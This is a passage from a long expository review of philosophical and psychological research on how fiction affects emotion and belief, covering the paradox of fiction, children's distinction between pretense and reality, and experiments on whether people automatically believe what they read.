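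Partial belief doesn't avoid the problem. Walton argues that even a slight suspicion that the slime was real would make Charles consider calling the police and warning his family, but he considers neither. Katherine Thomson-Jones adds that someone who believed an army of film zombies was real would be too frightened to appreciate the special effects. People may lose track of where they are for a second or two, but Gregory Currie points out that this is too brief to explain emotions that last for much of a book.

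The visual system processes a face in a film much as it would a real one. Jake Quilty-Dunn argues, more modestly, that this produces a perceptual belief that a person is there, alongside the considered belief that there isn't one. The perceptual belief might be too isolated to make Charles call the police. This resembles Gendler's alief, an automatic response that can conflict with what someone knows. Even if Quilty-Dunn is right about films, his proposal can't explain why readers cry over *Anna Karenina*, because printed words don't look like a person.

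Gander and colleagues mention a brain-imaging study that also seems to count against partial belief. People reading *Harry Potter* showed more activity in the amygdala, a brain region often associated with emotion, when the events were more magical. If emotion depended on belief, we might expect readers to react less to events they know are impossible. But magical events may also be more surprising, which could explain the result, so the study is only weak evidence.

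### Does calling a story true make it more moving?

If readers' emotions come from partly believing a story, telling them that it really happened should strengthen the belief and therefore the emotions. In *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017) tested whether labelling a story as true changes how people experience it. They recruited Dutch readers online and analysed data from 1,742 people who completed all the main tasks.

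Each person read one of four short stories, all under 900 words. Beforehand, the researchers told about half the readers that the writer was a columnist who wrote about his everyday life and was always inspired by a real event. They told the others that he wrote fictional stories inspired by his imagination. The researchers assigned readers to the two groups at random and otherwise presented the stories in the same way.

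Afterwards, readers rated how absorbed they were, how vividly they pictured events and how strongly they engaged with the main character's feelings. They also rated how well words such as "sad", "thrilling" and "emotional" described the story. The label had no reliable overall effect on any of these ratings or on reading time. The sample was large enough to detect quite small differences.

The one suggestive exception was that third-person stories seemed sadder to readers who thought they came from real events. But the researchers tested so many measures that this could easily be chance.

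The researchers acknowledge that their label may have been too subtle to work. A columnist can start from a real event and invent most of what follows, and readers know that novelists borrow from life. If both groups had similar ideas about how much of the story had happened, the result can't show whether belief affects emotion. They also accept that labels might matter more for stories with more emotional events.

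Earlier experiments used a more obvious contrast, telling people that a text came from either a newspaper or a novel. Rolf Zwaan found that people who thought they were reading news read faster and remembered the situation better, while those who thought they were reading literature remembered the exact wording better. Hartung and colleagues think these differences come from people's reasons for reading newspapers and novels rather than from whether they think the events are true.

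Studies of emotion itself have had mixed results. Hartung and colleagues report that Sperduti and colleagues (2016) found weaker negative feelings toward fictional material than toward factual material, although arousal (how stirred up people were) was the same for both. A 2009 study by Thalia Goldstein found no difference in emotional response. Friend mentions a study by Florian Cova and colleagues in which people reacted less intensely to fiction than to non-fiction.

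A weaker reaction to fiction than to true stories wouldn't show that readers half believe the fiction. Carroll and Lamarque can accept that belief adds to an emotion without being necessary for it. Someone who learns that a sad story is true could easily become sadder, because they now have a real person to feel sorry for as well as the scenes they imagined.

Equal reactions are harder to explain with the half-belief theory, but a defender could say that an absorbing story produces the same partial belief whether it is labelled fact or fiction. To test this, researchers would have to measure belief separately, for example by asking readers how much of the story they think happened and whether they would bet on it. If readers who were sure that none of it was true still cried as much as the others, there would be little reason to think their tears depended on belief.

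### Is it irrational to weep for Anna Karenina?

Radford accepted that people have real emotions about characters they don't believe in, and concluded that this involves them in "inconsistency and so incoherence". He compared them to a tennis player who sees his shot heading for the net and gives a little jump to lift it over, even though he knows that jumping cannot help.

Friend thinks many philosophers misunderstand the inconsistency that Radford describes. They think it consists in accepting all three claims of the paradox, so that rejecting one of them answers him. She reads him as saying that people have emotions that their own evidence doesn't support. For example, it makes no sense to stay angry with someone for betraying you once you know that he is innocent. A reader's pity for Anna seems to have the same fault, since the reader knows that there is nobody to pity. This criticism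 can stand even if emotions don't require belief.

Tamar Gendler and Karson Kovakovich reply that people need emotions about imagined events to make good decisions. They cite a gambling experiment by Antonio Damasio and colleagues in which people had to learn by experience which choices were riskier. Healthy participants began to sweat slightly before making a risky choice, and their play improved, even before they could say which choices were risky. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex did not sweat in anticipation, and their play never improved, even once they knew which choices were risky.

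A person making a plan can only imagine what might go wrong, because it hasn't happened yet. If they felt nothing about imagined losses, they might know that an option was dangerous and choose it anyway. So it is useful to be able to feel emotions about imagined events, and someone who can will probably feel them about events in novels too.

Friend gives three reasons why this doesn't answer Radford. First, the gamblers' reactions were closer to reflexes than to full emotions such as pity. Second, the experiment showed that people need such reactions to choose well, but it didn't show that the reactions are a reliable guide, and gut feelings can badly mislead people. Third, a useful emotion can still be unjustified. Radford considered emotions about fiction one of the great pleasures of life, so he could agree that they are worth having.

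She herself suggests that emotions have to fit a person's beliefs about the real world mainly when they guide action there. Someone planning a dinner party may enjoy picturing herself making wonderful dishes by twitching her nose, like the witch in the television series *Bewitched*, but it would be irrational to plan the menu around that feeling. Someone reading about Anna has no such decision to make, so the reader's pity for Anna doesn't have to fit those beliefs in the same way.

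Emotions about fiction can still be mistaken by the story's own standards. A reader can reasonably worry that Mr Hyde will harm Dr Jekyll until learning that the two are the same man. The worry rests on a mistake about the story and doesn't involve believing that either man exists.

### When is an emotion leakage?

An emotion about fiction is leakage if it changes what someone believes, feels or does about real things, and the person has no good reason for the change apart from the fiction. Crying for Mercutio isn't leakage, because the sadness is about Mercutio and changes nothing else.

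The strength and duration of an emotion don't settle whether a reader half believes the story. Radford notes that grief for a character usually ends with the performance, but a reader who is still sad about Anna a week later isn't necessarily mistaken about anything. A much briefer feeling can be leakage, as when Charles flinches from a green puddle on his walk home from the cinema.

Friend gives an example of an emotion that stays in quarantine. Suppose someone believes that the real Richard III was a good king whom Tudor propagandists slandered. Watching Shakespeare's play, he condemns Richard and thinks he deserves to die. Afterwards, he admires the real Richard as much as ever. His two attitudes don't conflict, any more than imagining a cup is full conflicts with knowing it is empty. But if he left the theatre disliking the real king and stopped defending him, without having learned anything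 new about him, the play would have leaked into his feelings and actions.

Fear is harder to judge, because the dangers in stories often exist in real life too. Radford describes a man who remembers that his sister will soon fly to the United States, pictures the plane crashing and finds tears in his eyes. Radford says the man may overestimate the chance of a crash, or may just worry more easily than most people.

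Now suppose a film about a plane crash prompted his reaction. If it raised his estimate of how often planes crash, the film has leaked into his beliefs, because an invented crash is not evidence of how common real ones are. If his estimate stays the same but he begs his sister not to go, the film has leaked into his actions. If he sheds a tear and wishes her a good flight, it's hard to say what he has done wrong. If the film was about cancer and his sister was seriously ill, it might only have reminded him of a danger he already had good reason to fear.

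Walton mentions a child who knows that the slime in a film isn't real but begins to wonder whether something like it might exist, and has nightmares for days. The suspicion is leakage if the film is the child's only reason for it. The nightmares are a less clear case because they may come from the suspicion or may just replay the film, which wouldn't mean that the child believes such a monster exists.

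Researchers could separate these outcomes by randomly assigning people to watch a film about a plane crash or an equally upsetting film about something else. A few weeks later, they could ask both groups how likely a plane crash is and let them choose a plane or train ticket. If the first group gave higher estimates or chose the train more often, the film would have leaked into their beliefs, whether or not anyone had cried while watching it.

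## Do young children confuse pretense with reality?

Young children rarely confuse pretense with reality. By about three, most can say that a pretend or imagined thing is not real, although some still go and check. Radford implied otherwise when he rejected the idea that playgoers forget a play isn't real on the grounds that it would make adults like children. Younger schoolchildren are also less likely than older ones to repeat a story's false facts, which is the opposite of what one would expect if children simply got better with age at keeping fiction out of their beliefs.

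### What three-year-olds understand

According to Paul Harris's *Children's Imagination*, most children have begun to pretend by their second birthday, for example by holding a cup to a doll's lips. Jean Piaget, whose observations of children dominated developmental psychology for much of the last century, thought that young children constantly confused what was in their minds with what was real. Bunce's *Children's understanding of distinctions between 'real' and 'not-real'* (2007) reviews later experiments, which suggest that young children are much better at telling the two apart than Piaget thought.

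In one experiment, Harris and Kavanaugh had two-year-olds watch a naughty teddy pour make-believe tea over a pig. They then gave the children a towel and asked them to dry the pig, and the children understood what to do. Gendler calls this mirroring. By three, children also know that a sponge is still a sponge when someone pretends it is a truck.

Wellman and Estes asked children aged three to five about pairs such as a boy who has a cookie and a boy who is only thinking about one. The children generally knew which cookie someone could see, and which one the boy could eat tomorrow. They sorted things into "real" and "not real" correctly 88% of the time. They also understood that people can dream about a flying dog although no such dog exists.

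*The Red Spots Are Now Lava, We Shouldn't Step on Them* describes two influential, competing accounts of how children keep pretense separate from reality. Alan Leslie and his colleagues think a child represents the pretense as somebody's attitude, which keeps "the cup is full" separate from what she knows about the cup. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich think she can pretend without thinking about anyone's mind, because she stores pretend content in a separate mental workspace, which they call the Possible World Box. On both accounts, this separation is part of pretending from the beginning, because a toddler without it would mistakenly believe that the empty cup was full.

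A three-year-old can evidently know that an imagined object differs from a real one and still be unsure whether imagining something can make it real. Woolley and Wellman told children about a character who imagined a red bear inside an empty box. About half of the three-year-olds said the character would find a bear there. After imagining a pencil in an empty box themselves, a similar number expected to find a real one.

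### The monster in the box

The best-known evidence of confusion comes from experiments that Harris and his colleagues published in 1991. They first asked four- and six-year-olds whether things such as a cup, an imaginary cup and an imagined flying witch were real, and whether other people could see them. Between 86% and 90% of the answers were correct.

Children in a further experiment imagined a puppy in one box and a monster in another. They chose which box they would put a finger into, and said whether they would rather use a stick. Most insisted the monster was pretend, but they tended to avoid its box and preferred the stick when they did approach it. In another version, the experimenter left the room while a camera recorded the children. When the experimenter came back, the children's answers suggested they were no longer certain what was in the boxes. Harris and his colleagues concluded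 that children distinguish fantasy from reality but are tempted to believe in things they have only imagined.

The researchers suggested two possible reasons for the temptation. Children may be unsure whether things can pass from imagination into the world, which the researchers called transmigration. Or imagining a monster may make the possibility of one come to mind more easily, and people tend to judge a possibility more likely when it comes to mind easily. Psychologists call this availability, and it affects adults too.

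Critics proposed explanations in which the children had no doubt about what was real. The children might have been afraid of a monster they knew was pretend, just as adults avoid sugar from a bottle they labelled "cyanide" themselves. They might still have been playing, or have suspected that the experimenter was trying to trick them.

Fear can't be the whole explanation. Johnson and Harris (1994) repeated the experiment with an imaginary fairy or ice-cream cone. When asked whether it was really in the box or they were just pretending, 84% of the children said they were pretending. The experimenter then left for two minutes. Some children opened the box where they had imagined the fairy or ice cream, and admitted afterwards that they had wondered whether it was there. Others mostly ignored the boxes and insisted they were empty.

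The first group sometimes used magic to explain how the thing could have got there, but children rarely suggested that imagining it had created it. Johnson and Harris took this as evidence for availability and against transmigration. Woolley later objected that children who have to explain why they looked in an empty box may make up a reason. This is a fair objection to the evidence from magical explanations, but a weaker one to the evidence from looking, since some children opened the boxes before anyone asked them for an explanation.

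Woolley and Phelps (1994) gave children a practical reason to tell a real object from an imagined one. One box held a real sock, and the children imagined a sock in another. When an adult came in needing a sock, almost every child handed over the box with the real one, although three-year-olds were more likely than older children to say the other box really had a sock in it too. Similarly, far fewer adults objected to a murderer's sweater when avoiding it would cost them money.

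This result shows that children don't treat imagined socks as equivalent to real ones, but it doesn't rule out a slight suspicion that the imagined ones are real. A child who thought there was a one in ten chance of a sock in the second box would still hand over the first, but might well look inside the second if left alone with nothing to lose.

### Were the children still playing?

*Make-Believe and Reality* (Golomb and Galasso, 1995) reports two studies, the first with 19 four-year-olds and the second with 75 three- and four-year-olds. In the second study, either the child or the adult invented the creature, which was either nice or nasty. Most children again said the creature was pretend. From what the children said and did when they opened the boxes, Golomb and Galasso concluded that the children were continuing the game and had not lost track of what was real.

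Alison Bourchier and Alyson Davis criticised this study because the experimenter stayed in the room, which may have discouraged children from opening the boxes or doing anything silly. The study's researchers had also offered the children toys and clearly ended the game, so it was impossible to tell which of these had affected the children.

In a study published in 2000, Bourchier and Davis compared imagining animals in boxes with putting pictures of animals in them. They explicitly ended the pretense before leaving each child alone. Children treated the boxes in much the same way after either task, and those who opened boxes chose animals they would like to hold and avoided the others. Bourchier and Davis argued that both tasks made the animals easier to think of, and that the children weren't continuing a game, since they also opened boxes when they had only put a picture inside.

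The comparison is weaker than it looks, because children could behave similarly in the two tasks for different reasons. A box with a picture in it isn't empty, so a child may open it simply to look at the picture, and may prefer a picture of a puppy to one of a spider.

In the same experiment, more six- and seven-year-olds than four- and five-year-olds opened the boxes when the experimenter was away. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that children confuse imagination with reality because they are immature, since the younger children should then be more easily confused. Bourchier and Davis suggested that the older children may have suspected a trick. That would be reasonable, given that an adult had drawn attention to the boxes and then left.

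Availability and curiosity together probably explain most of the box-opening. Imagining a fairy in a box makes a child think of the possibility, and lifting the lid is so easy that even a slight doubt that the box is empty makes it worth looking. Many adults would also look if they thought nobody was watching. If imagining the fairy created the doubt, this is a mild form of leakage.

### Asking whether something is "real"

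Some apparent confusion comes from how the questions are worded. Bunce points out that "real" can mean that something exists or that it is authentic. A child who calls a Father Christmas "real" may mean that he isn't just a man in a costume. In her studies, children used both meanings to justify their answers about fantasy characters. She then devised a task that avoided the word, in which children chose suitable characters for roles in real-life and cartoon scenes, including a fire. In this task, they showed a better understanding that fantasy characters were fictional than when they sorted characters into "real" and "not real".

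Forcing children to choose one answer can also hide their doubts, so Sharon and Woolley (2004), in *Do monsters dream?*, added a "not sure" option to the usual sorting task. Without that option, researchers can't distinguish a child who believes in monsters from one who is unsure and guesses.

It is also hard to tell whether children believe what they say about imaginary friends. In the experiments reported in *My Neighbor*, children who had imaginary companions attributed biological and mental states to an invisible, imaginary agent, while children without companions did not. The researchers judged that nearly all of the children were serious and not pretending, but children can be serious about a game. A child who says that her invisible friend gets hungry may be reporting what is true in the game, much as an adult might earnestly say that Sherlock Holmes was clever.

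### Why older children repeat more of a story's errors

The box experiments concern things children know they have made up, but stories also contain claims about the real world. Fazio and Marsh (2008), in *Older, not younger, children learn more false facts from stories*, had children in the early school years listen to stories containing correct and incorrect facts, and later gave them a general-knowledge test. Children of all ages answered more questions correctly after hearing the right answer in a story, but, surprisingly, only the older ones repeated the false answers.

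The older children repeated more of the stories' errors than the younger children did, even though they were better at remembering where they had heard things. If leakage came from an immature ability to quarantine fiction from belief, the younger children should have repeated more. Their poorer memory for sources should also have made them more likely to mistake a story's claim for something they had learned elsewhere.

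Fazio and Marsh's explanation is that a true fact in a story can revive knowledge a child already has, so even a faint memory of the story helps. A false fact is new to the child, who has to form a memory of it before she can repeat it, and older children are better at forming such memories.

So a child repeats an error only if she both remembers it and relies on it:

P(repeats the error) = P(remembers it) × P(relies on it, given that she remembers it)

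A low leakage rate may reflect poor memory rather than good quarantine, as with people who have dementia. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that younger children remember 20% of a story's errors and rely on 80% of those, so they repeat 16% of the errors. If older children remember 80% and rely on only 40% of those, they repeat 32%, twice as many, even though they are half as trusting.

Younger children might accept the errors if they didn't have to recall them. A study of repeated statements suggests this, though it didn't use stories. Vanderbilt University's *Study shows that repeated statements are more often judged to be true* (2020) reports that Lisa Fazio and her team found repetition made statements seem truer to five-year-olds, ten-year-olds and adults to a similar degree. Knowing the facts didn't protect any of them from believing repeated falsehoods. The participants only had to judge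 a statement, not recall an answer, so five-year-olds may be as easily misled as older people when memory matters less.

In most experiments where people witness an event and then receive misleading information about it, younger children are more easily misled than older children. But *The Malleability of Developmental Trends in Neutral and Negative Memory Illusions* reports that this trend can be reversed under certain conditions, so the result with stories is less anomalous than it first appears.

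### When children reject too much

Picture books often mix facts with fantasy. A book might teach a child about cavies, a kind of rodent, through characters that talk and wear clothes. The child then has to learn the facts without concluding that real cavies wear clothes. *The Role of Book Features in Young Children's Transfer of Information* reports that children tend to err by rejecting facts they could have learned, rather than by absorbing too much of the fantasy. Jacqueline Woolley and Maliki Ghossainy call young children "naive skeptics" for this reason. Their caution resembles that of the adults who made less use of false information from unrealistic stories.

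Many children believe in Santa Claus and the Tooth Fairy, so it may seem strange to call children skeptics, as *Revisiting the fantasy reality distinction* acknowledges. But adults tell children that Santa exists and leave presents as evidence, so this belief comes from deception and isn't leakage from fiction. Deception had the same effect in an experiment described in *Children's ideas about what can really happen* (Payir, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021). Researchers invented a "Candy Witch" who visits at Halloween and swaps children's sweets for a toy, and most of the preschoolers came to believe in her after hearing about her repeatedly.

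### How upbringing affects what children think is fictional

By age five or six, children who haven't been told whether a story is true usually decide by asking whether its events could happen. In *Judgments About Fact and Fiction by Children From Religious and Nonreligious Backgrounds*, Corriveau, Chen and Harris (2015) tested how religion affects these judgments. They told short stories about unfamiliar people to 66 children in Massachusetts and asked whether each person was real or pretend.

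The stories came in three versions. In one, God sends Joseph dreams that warn of terrible storms. In another, Joseph uses magical powers to see the future. In the realistic version, he is good at reading the clouds. The table shows how often children said the character was real.

| Children's background | Realistic story | Religious story | Magical story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public school, no church | 83% | 6% | 13% |
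| Public school, church | 77% | 75% | 33% |
| Religious school, no church | 89% | 80% | 42% |
| Religious school and church | 88% | 83% | 48% |

The secular children treated miracles much like magic. Corriveau and colleagues see this as evidence against the theory that children are "born believers", naturally inclined to accept beings with superhuman powers. The children with religious backgrounds mostly thought the characters in the religious stories were real, and were less sure than the secular children that those in the magical stories were pretend.

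A second experiment, with 33 children, tested whether the magical stories had only reminded religious children of the Bible. The characters had everyday names such as John, and the stories didn't mention God. In some stories the sea parted, as it does in the Bible, and in others a mountain parted. Religious children called 50% of the characters real, and secular children called 16% real. Whether the event was biblical made no reliable difference. Corriveau and colleagues suggest that children who have learned about miracles have a broader idea of what can happen.

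In the second experiment, the religious children sorted well-known historical and fictional characters almost perfectly, averaging 5.88 out of 6, so they can tell fact from fiction. Their 50% for the unfamiliar characters is what guessing would produce, and they had no "not sure" option. The researchers also didn't randomly assign children to religious or secular upbringings, so other differences between the families could explain some of the gap.

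These judgments aren't direct evidence about quarantine either, because the children didn't know beforehand which characters were invented. A child who has learned from adults she trusts that a sea once parted is applying what they taught her when she concludes that John may be real. The realistic stories better illustrate how a child might mistake fiction for fact, because every group usually thought the characters in them were real people. Judging the same way, they would think that Tom Sawyer was real.

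Payir and colleagues repeated the comparison with 141 American children aged five to eleven. Their statistical model implies that a typical secular child called about 25% of the religious stories real, and a typical religious child about 49%. The two groups didn't differ reliably on magical stories, but this is only weak evidence against the earlier finding, because hardly any children thought those stories were real, which would make a difference hard to detect. When they explained their answers, religious children appealed to causes as often as secular children did, but they accepted God as one of the causes.

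Results from other countries are mixed. Payir and colleagues report that a study in Iran also found that children with more exposure to religious teaching were more likely to judge magical characters real, but one in Colombia found no effect of religious education on what children thought possible. The Colombian researchers pointed out that they had asked whether a kind of event could really happen, while the others had asked whether a particular character or event was real. A child might well think that seas can't normally part but that one did for Moses.

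## Why would the human mind let fiction affect belief?

Even toddlers can distinguish what they imagine from what they believe, so it is puzzling that adults pick up errors from novels. One explanation is that people can't understand a claim without briefly believing it. Other explanations are that checking every claim would take more effort than it is worth, that stories exist partly to train or teach people, and that people remember mental images much as they remember things they have seen.

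### Does understanding a claim mean believing it?

Descartes thought that people first understand an idea and then decide whether to accept it. Spinoza thought that understanding an idea includes accepting it, and that people can reject it only afterwards. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert tested these two views in experiments. The philosopher Justin Steinberg separates two claims in the resulting theory, that people initially accept whatever they comprehend and that rejecting an idea comes later and takes more effort.

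*Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) compares the mind to a library of a few million books, mostly non-fiction. The librarian could put a red tag on every novel and a blue tag on everything else, or save time by tagging only the novels. With the second system, a new novel that she hasn't read yet looks just like non-fiction. Gilbert and colleagues suspected that memory also tags only false ideas.

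Both systems give the same answers if the librarian has time to finish, so the researchers interrupted people who were learning whether a claim was true. If memory tags only falsehoods, interruption should make people mistake false claims for true ones, but not the reverse.

In the first experiment, 35 students read sentences that supposedly taught them Hopi vocabulary, such as "A twyrin is a doctor". The words were nonsense, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The word "true" or "false" followed most sentences. On a few trials, a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after this word appeared, and the student had to press a button immediately. The table shows the students' later true-or-false judgments. They gave neither answer for the remaining sentences.

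| Sentence | Right verdict | Opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|
| True, not interrupted | 55% | 22% |
| True, interrupted | 58% | 17% |
| False, not interrupted | 55% | 21% |
| False, interrupted | 35% | 33% |

The tone affected only the false sentences, as Spinoza's theory predicts. Students called 8% of the sentences they had never seen false and only 3% true, so they were not guessing "true" whenever they had forgotten a sentence.

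But this evidence is thin. Each student saw only two interrupted false sentences, so the 12-point rise in false sentences mistaken for true ones amounts to about eight answers in the whole experiment. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time.

Readers know before they start that a novel is invented, so it matters whether people can choose to begin from disbelief. The second experiment tested this with films of smiling men, some supposedly happy and others sad and faking. Students learned whether each smile was real or fake either just before or just after seeing it. Interrupting the students cut their right answers about fake smiles from 65% to 35% but didn't reduce those about real ones. Learning the truth first made no detectable difference, so Gilbert and colleagues concluded that people can't easily switch to treating information as false from the start.

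That conclusion rests on only 18 students, each of whom saw just one interrupted fake smile with the label before it and one with the label after it. A simpler explanation for the errors is that students forgot the label and went by the face, which was always smiling. After an interruption, they judged 65% of the real smiles and 35% of the fake ones correctly, so they seem to have called about two-thirds of the men happy whatever the label said. Forgetting the label would produce the same pattern.

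In a third experiment, 30 students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark, such as that it has white fur. They were more likely to judge a false statement about glarks true if they had speed-read it about ten seconds earlier. This result also fits Spinoza's theory, but the illusory truth effect could produce it too, whether or not the students believed the statement when they first read it.

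The 1993 experiments more closely resemble reading a story labeled as fiction. In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone gave people information about a criminal defendant, with the false statements labeled, and asked them to recommend a prison sentence. Some readers also had to look for the number 5 in digits moving past. Yudkowsky's essay *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?* (2007) reports the results. The distracted readers recommended 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime and nearly twice as long when they made it sound worse. Readers without the extra task recommended 6.03 and 7.03 years, respectively.

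Distraction therefore made the false statements much more influential. But readers who chose a harsher sentence may not have believed those statements. Picturing a cruel detail may make a reader angrier at the defendant even if they know the detail is false, much as people avoid sugar from a bottle labelled "cyanide" even though they know it is sugar.

### Later experiments on automatic belief

In 2005, Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov pointed out that learning that a claim is false sometimes tells people very little. If a twyrin is not a doctor, it could be almost anything else. But if it is false that someone eats meat, that person is a vegetarian. Hasson and his colleagues found that interrupting people weakened their memory that a statement was false only when knowing it was false told them little. People apparently did not store the other false statements as true.

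Their second experiment measured how quickly people recognised words that a statement implied. People were faster when they knew the statement was true than when they knew it was false or had no information about whether it was true. If people believed statements by default, they should have been as fast without that information as when they knew the statement was true, but they were slower.

Errors in stories, such as the remark about the Atlantic, are often of the uninformative kind, so readers may easily forget that such a claim was doubtful, even if they never automatically believed it.

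In 2013, Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder tested how people tag statements as true or false in memory. People read trivia from three sources, one always right, one always wrong and one right half the time. Some of them knew beforehand how reliable each source was. Knowing this improved their memory for the sources of true and false statements, but not for the sources of uncertain ones. They remembered truth and falsity equally well, even after a week. That looks more like Descartes's library, with one tag for true and another for false, and it suggests that knowing a source's reliability in advance helps people label what they read.

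The claim that rejection takes effort has also run into trouble, because Abendroth and Richter's spelling task suggests that people check some claims automatically.

Mandelbaum (2014) defends the theory anyway. He thinks human minds are built so that nobody can consider an idea without believing it, if only for a moment, whether the idea comes from perception or imagination. In his view, if a speaker announces that the next few sentences will all be false and then reads them out, the audience will still briefly believe each one. He grants that this sounds odd, since it seems that people could listen without believing any of them.

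A 1985 experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues gives this some support. They told people that the test scores they were about to receive would be made up. Like readers of a novel, these people knew in advance that the information was false, but the scores still affected how well they thought they had done.

Most philosophers who work on imagination hold instead that it is a different state from belief. Sinhababu's *Imagination and Belief* gives several reasons. A man can imagine that he is Spider-Man while believing that he isn't, and he won't try to shoot webs. He also doesn't combine what he imagines with what he believes when he reasons. He believes that Spider-Man doesn't exist, but he doesn't conclude that he himself doesn't exist.

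Mandelbaum can reply that the man rejects the belief too quickly to act on it or reason from it. But a belief that lasts a fraction of a second and changes nothing is hard to distinguish from mere understanding. Such a brief belief also can't explain leakage by itself, since the errors people take from stories last for minutes or weeks. The theory still has to explain why readers fail to reject those errors.

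### Is leakage the price of an efficient memory?

Tagging only false claims saves work if most claims are true. *Bias, Assent, and the Psychological Plausibility of Rational Irrationality* quotes a 1991 article in which Gilbert compared belief to perception. Most of what people see is real, so trusting their eyes lets them act quickly, and trusting what they hear may do the same.

This argument doesn't depend on automatic belief. Even people who could easily suspend judgment might do better to accept a story's background claims by default. Suppose that such a claim is true with probability p. Believing it brings a benefit b if it is true and a cost h if it is false, while ignoring it brings nothing:

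expected gain from accepting = p × b − (1 − p) × h

Accepting the claim is worthwhile when this is above zero, which is when:

p > h ÷ (h + b)

If an error does three times as much harm as a truth does good, the threshold is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. These numbers and the ones below are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the harms. With b = 1 and h = 3, a reader who accepts every background claim in a novel gains 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 per claim if 90% of them are accurate. If only 60% are accurate, the reader loses 0.6 per claim and would do better to ignore them all.

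Readers can also check the claim. If checking takes effort c and always gives the right answer, its expected gain is p × b − c. This is better than accepting the claim unchecked only if c is less than (1 − p) × h, the expected harm from errors. For the 90% novel, that harm is 0.3. A mistake about the largest ocean does most people almost no harm, so even a moment's checking may not be worth the effort.

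On this account, leakage should vary with how plausible a claim is, how trustworthy the book seems and how much an error matters. People do rely less on false claims from unreliable narrators and fantasy stories. But the effect of unreliable narrators was weak, and it is hard to say how large it should have been without knowing how much the errors mattered.

People also repeated errors about facts they had known with the highest confidence, which is harder to explain. Someone who knows that Edison is credited with the light bulb gains nothing by accepting Franklin. The efficiency account works only if checking even one's own memory takes effort and people do it only when something prompts them. This is reasonable, since stopping at every sentence to recall everything relevant would make reading very slow. But nobody has measured this effort, and unmeasured effort can be used to explain almost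 any result afterwards. A better test would be to tell readers before they start that they will lose money for each wrong answer. If leakage stayed the same, it would be hard to argue that people leave claims unchecked because errors matter little to them.

### Do stories exist to change people?

Some researchers think that carry-over is part of fiction's purpose. In 2001, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides proposed that people evolved to enjoy fiction because it lets them exercise mental abilities safely, much as play-fighting lets young animals practise for real fights. They also thought that people store fictional information separately from facts. Their theory therefore predicts that stories will change readers' skills and reactions without giving them false beliefs. If a story leaves a reader believing that the Atlantic is the largest ocean, the theory implies that this separation has failed.

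Raymond Mar and Keith Oatley suggested in 2008 that stories work as simplified models of social life. A flight simulator leaves out most of what happens at an airport but still teaches people to fly, and a novel might similarly teach readers how intentions and feelings affect each other. This theory allows for more changes in belief, at least about people in general.

The evidence for such training is modest. In 2013, David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported that reading a few pages of literary fiction made people better at identifying emotions from photographs of eyes, but later attempts to replicate the result failed. A 2018 meta-analysis of 14 experiments by David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir found that reading fiction improved performance on tests of social understanding by about 0.15 standard deviations. Coltan Scrivner and colleagues found that fans of horror films reported less distress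 early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The fans may have benefited from practice at being frightened, or calmer people may be more likely to enjoy horror films.

Stories may also pass on useful information or social rules. Daniel Smith and colleagues studied the Agta, a hunter-gatherer people in the Philippines, whose stories often promote cooperation and equality. Camps with more skilled storytellers were more cooperative. The researchers couldn't assign storytellers to camps at random, so people in cooperative camps may have more occasion to tell stories. People who learn from stories can also be misled by them. Gander and colleagues mention the concern that television dramas such as *Law and Order* shape jurors' ideas about the justice system.

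Edgar Dubourg and Nicolas Baumard argue that fiction is mainly entertainment. Storytellers hold people's attention by exaggerating things that already interest them for other reasons, including danger, attractive people and unexplored places. For example, Dubourg and Baumard attribute the appeal of imaginary worlds to people's interest in exploring. On this view, leakage is a side effect of paying close attention to stories that nobody designed to be accurate.

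The entertainment view seems to explain the content of popular stories better than the practice theory does. Readers who wanted practice for their own lives would presumably choose stories with fewer murders and more illnesses and car accidents. A defender of the practice theory could answer that people need the most help with dangers they rarely meet, but that doesn't explain why dragons are popular. Even if stories do train people, that wouldn't explain the errors in the quiz experiments, because believing a false statement about an ocean gives readers no useful practice and misinforms them.

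### Do mental images pass for perceptions?

Exposure therapy for a fear of dogs works even when patients only picture harmless dogs. Rivadulla-Duró explains this with her Prima Facie View, which holds that people's associations respond to a mental image at face value. The view builds on a model by the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn, in which seeing and visualising both put images on a kind of internal screen. To identify an object on the screen, a person compares it with associative memory, which links things that have occurred together. This comparison uses only the object's appearance, so associative memory responds the same way whether the object was seen or imagined.

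People use the same associations for imagined dogs as for real ones, so an imagined dog triggers the same fear. If nothing bad happens in the imagined meeting, the link between dogs and fear weakens for real dogs too.

Associations can also lead to beliefs. In one of Rivadulla-Duró's examples, someone often sees a neighbour digging in his garden at night and, at their partner's suggestion, repeatedly imagines him burying a corpse. Later they feel uneasy about him, borrow ingredients from someone else and tell friends he doesn't seem trustworthy. They have assumed, without thinking about it, that an uneasy feeling about a person must come from experience of that person.

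In a 1982 study, 47.4% of homeowners who had imagined using a cable television service later subscribed, compared with 19.5% of those who had only heard about its features. In a weight-loss programme, people who had positive fantasies about their future weight tended to lose less, perhaps because the fantasies had already given them some of the pleasure of succeeding. People in another experiment imagined picking up a card and seeing the four of diamonds. They knew this hadn't happened, but on a test of reaction times they responded to statements about it more as they would to true statements.

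Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. Imagining a cable service may also have made people think harder about its advantages. Rivadulla-Duró relies partly on studies in which imagining a pleasant meeting with someone from another group reduced prejudice. A 2014 replication project tested one such effect in 36 groups of participants and found only weak support for it.

Rivadulla-Duró also argues that automatic belief can't explain these effects. People with a phobia of dogs have heard and accepted many times that most dogs are harmless, but they improve only after meeting or picturing one. Imagined meetings also have larger effects when people imagine more detail or close their eyes. And someone who vividly imagines a stranger who looks exactly like their partner kissing another person is likely to feel bad, although the proposition that a stranger is kissing someone gives them no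 reason to. These are good reasons to think that images matter in such cases, but they don't show that people never automatically believe what they read.

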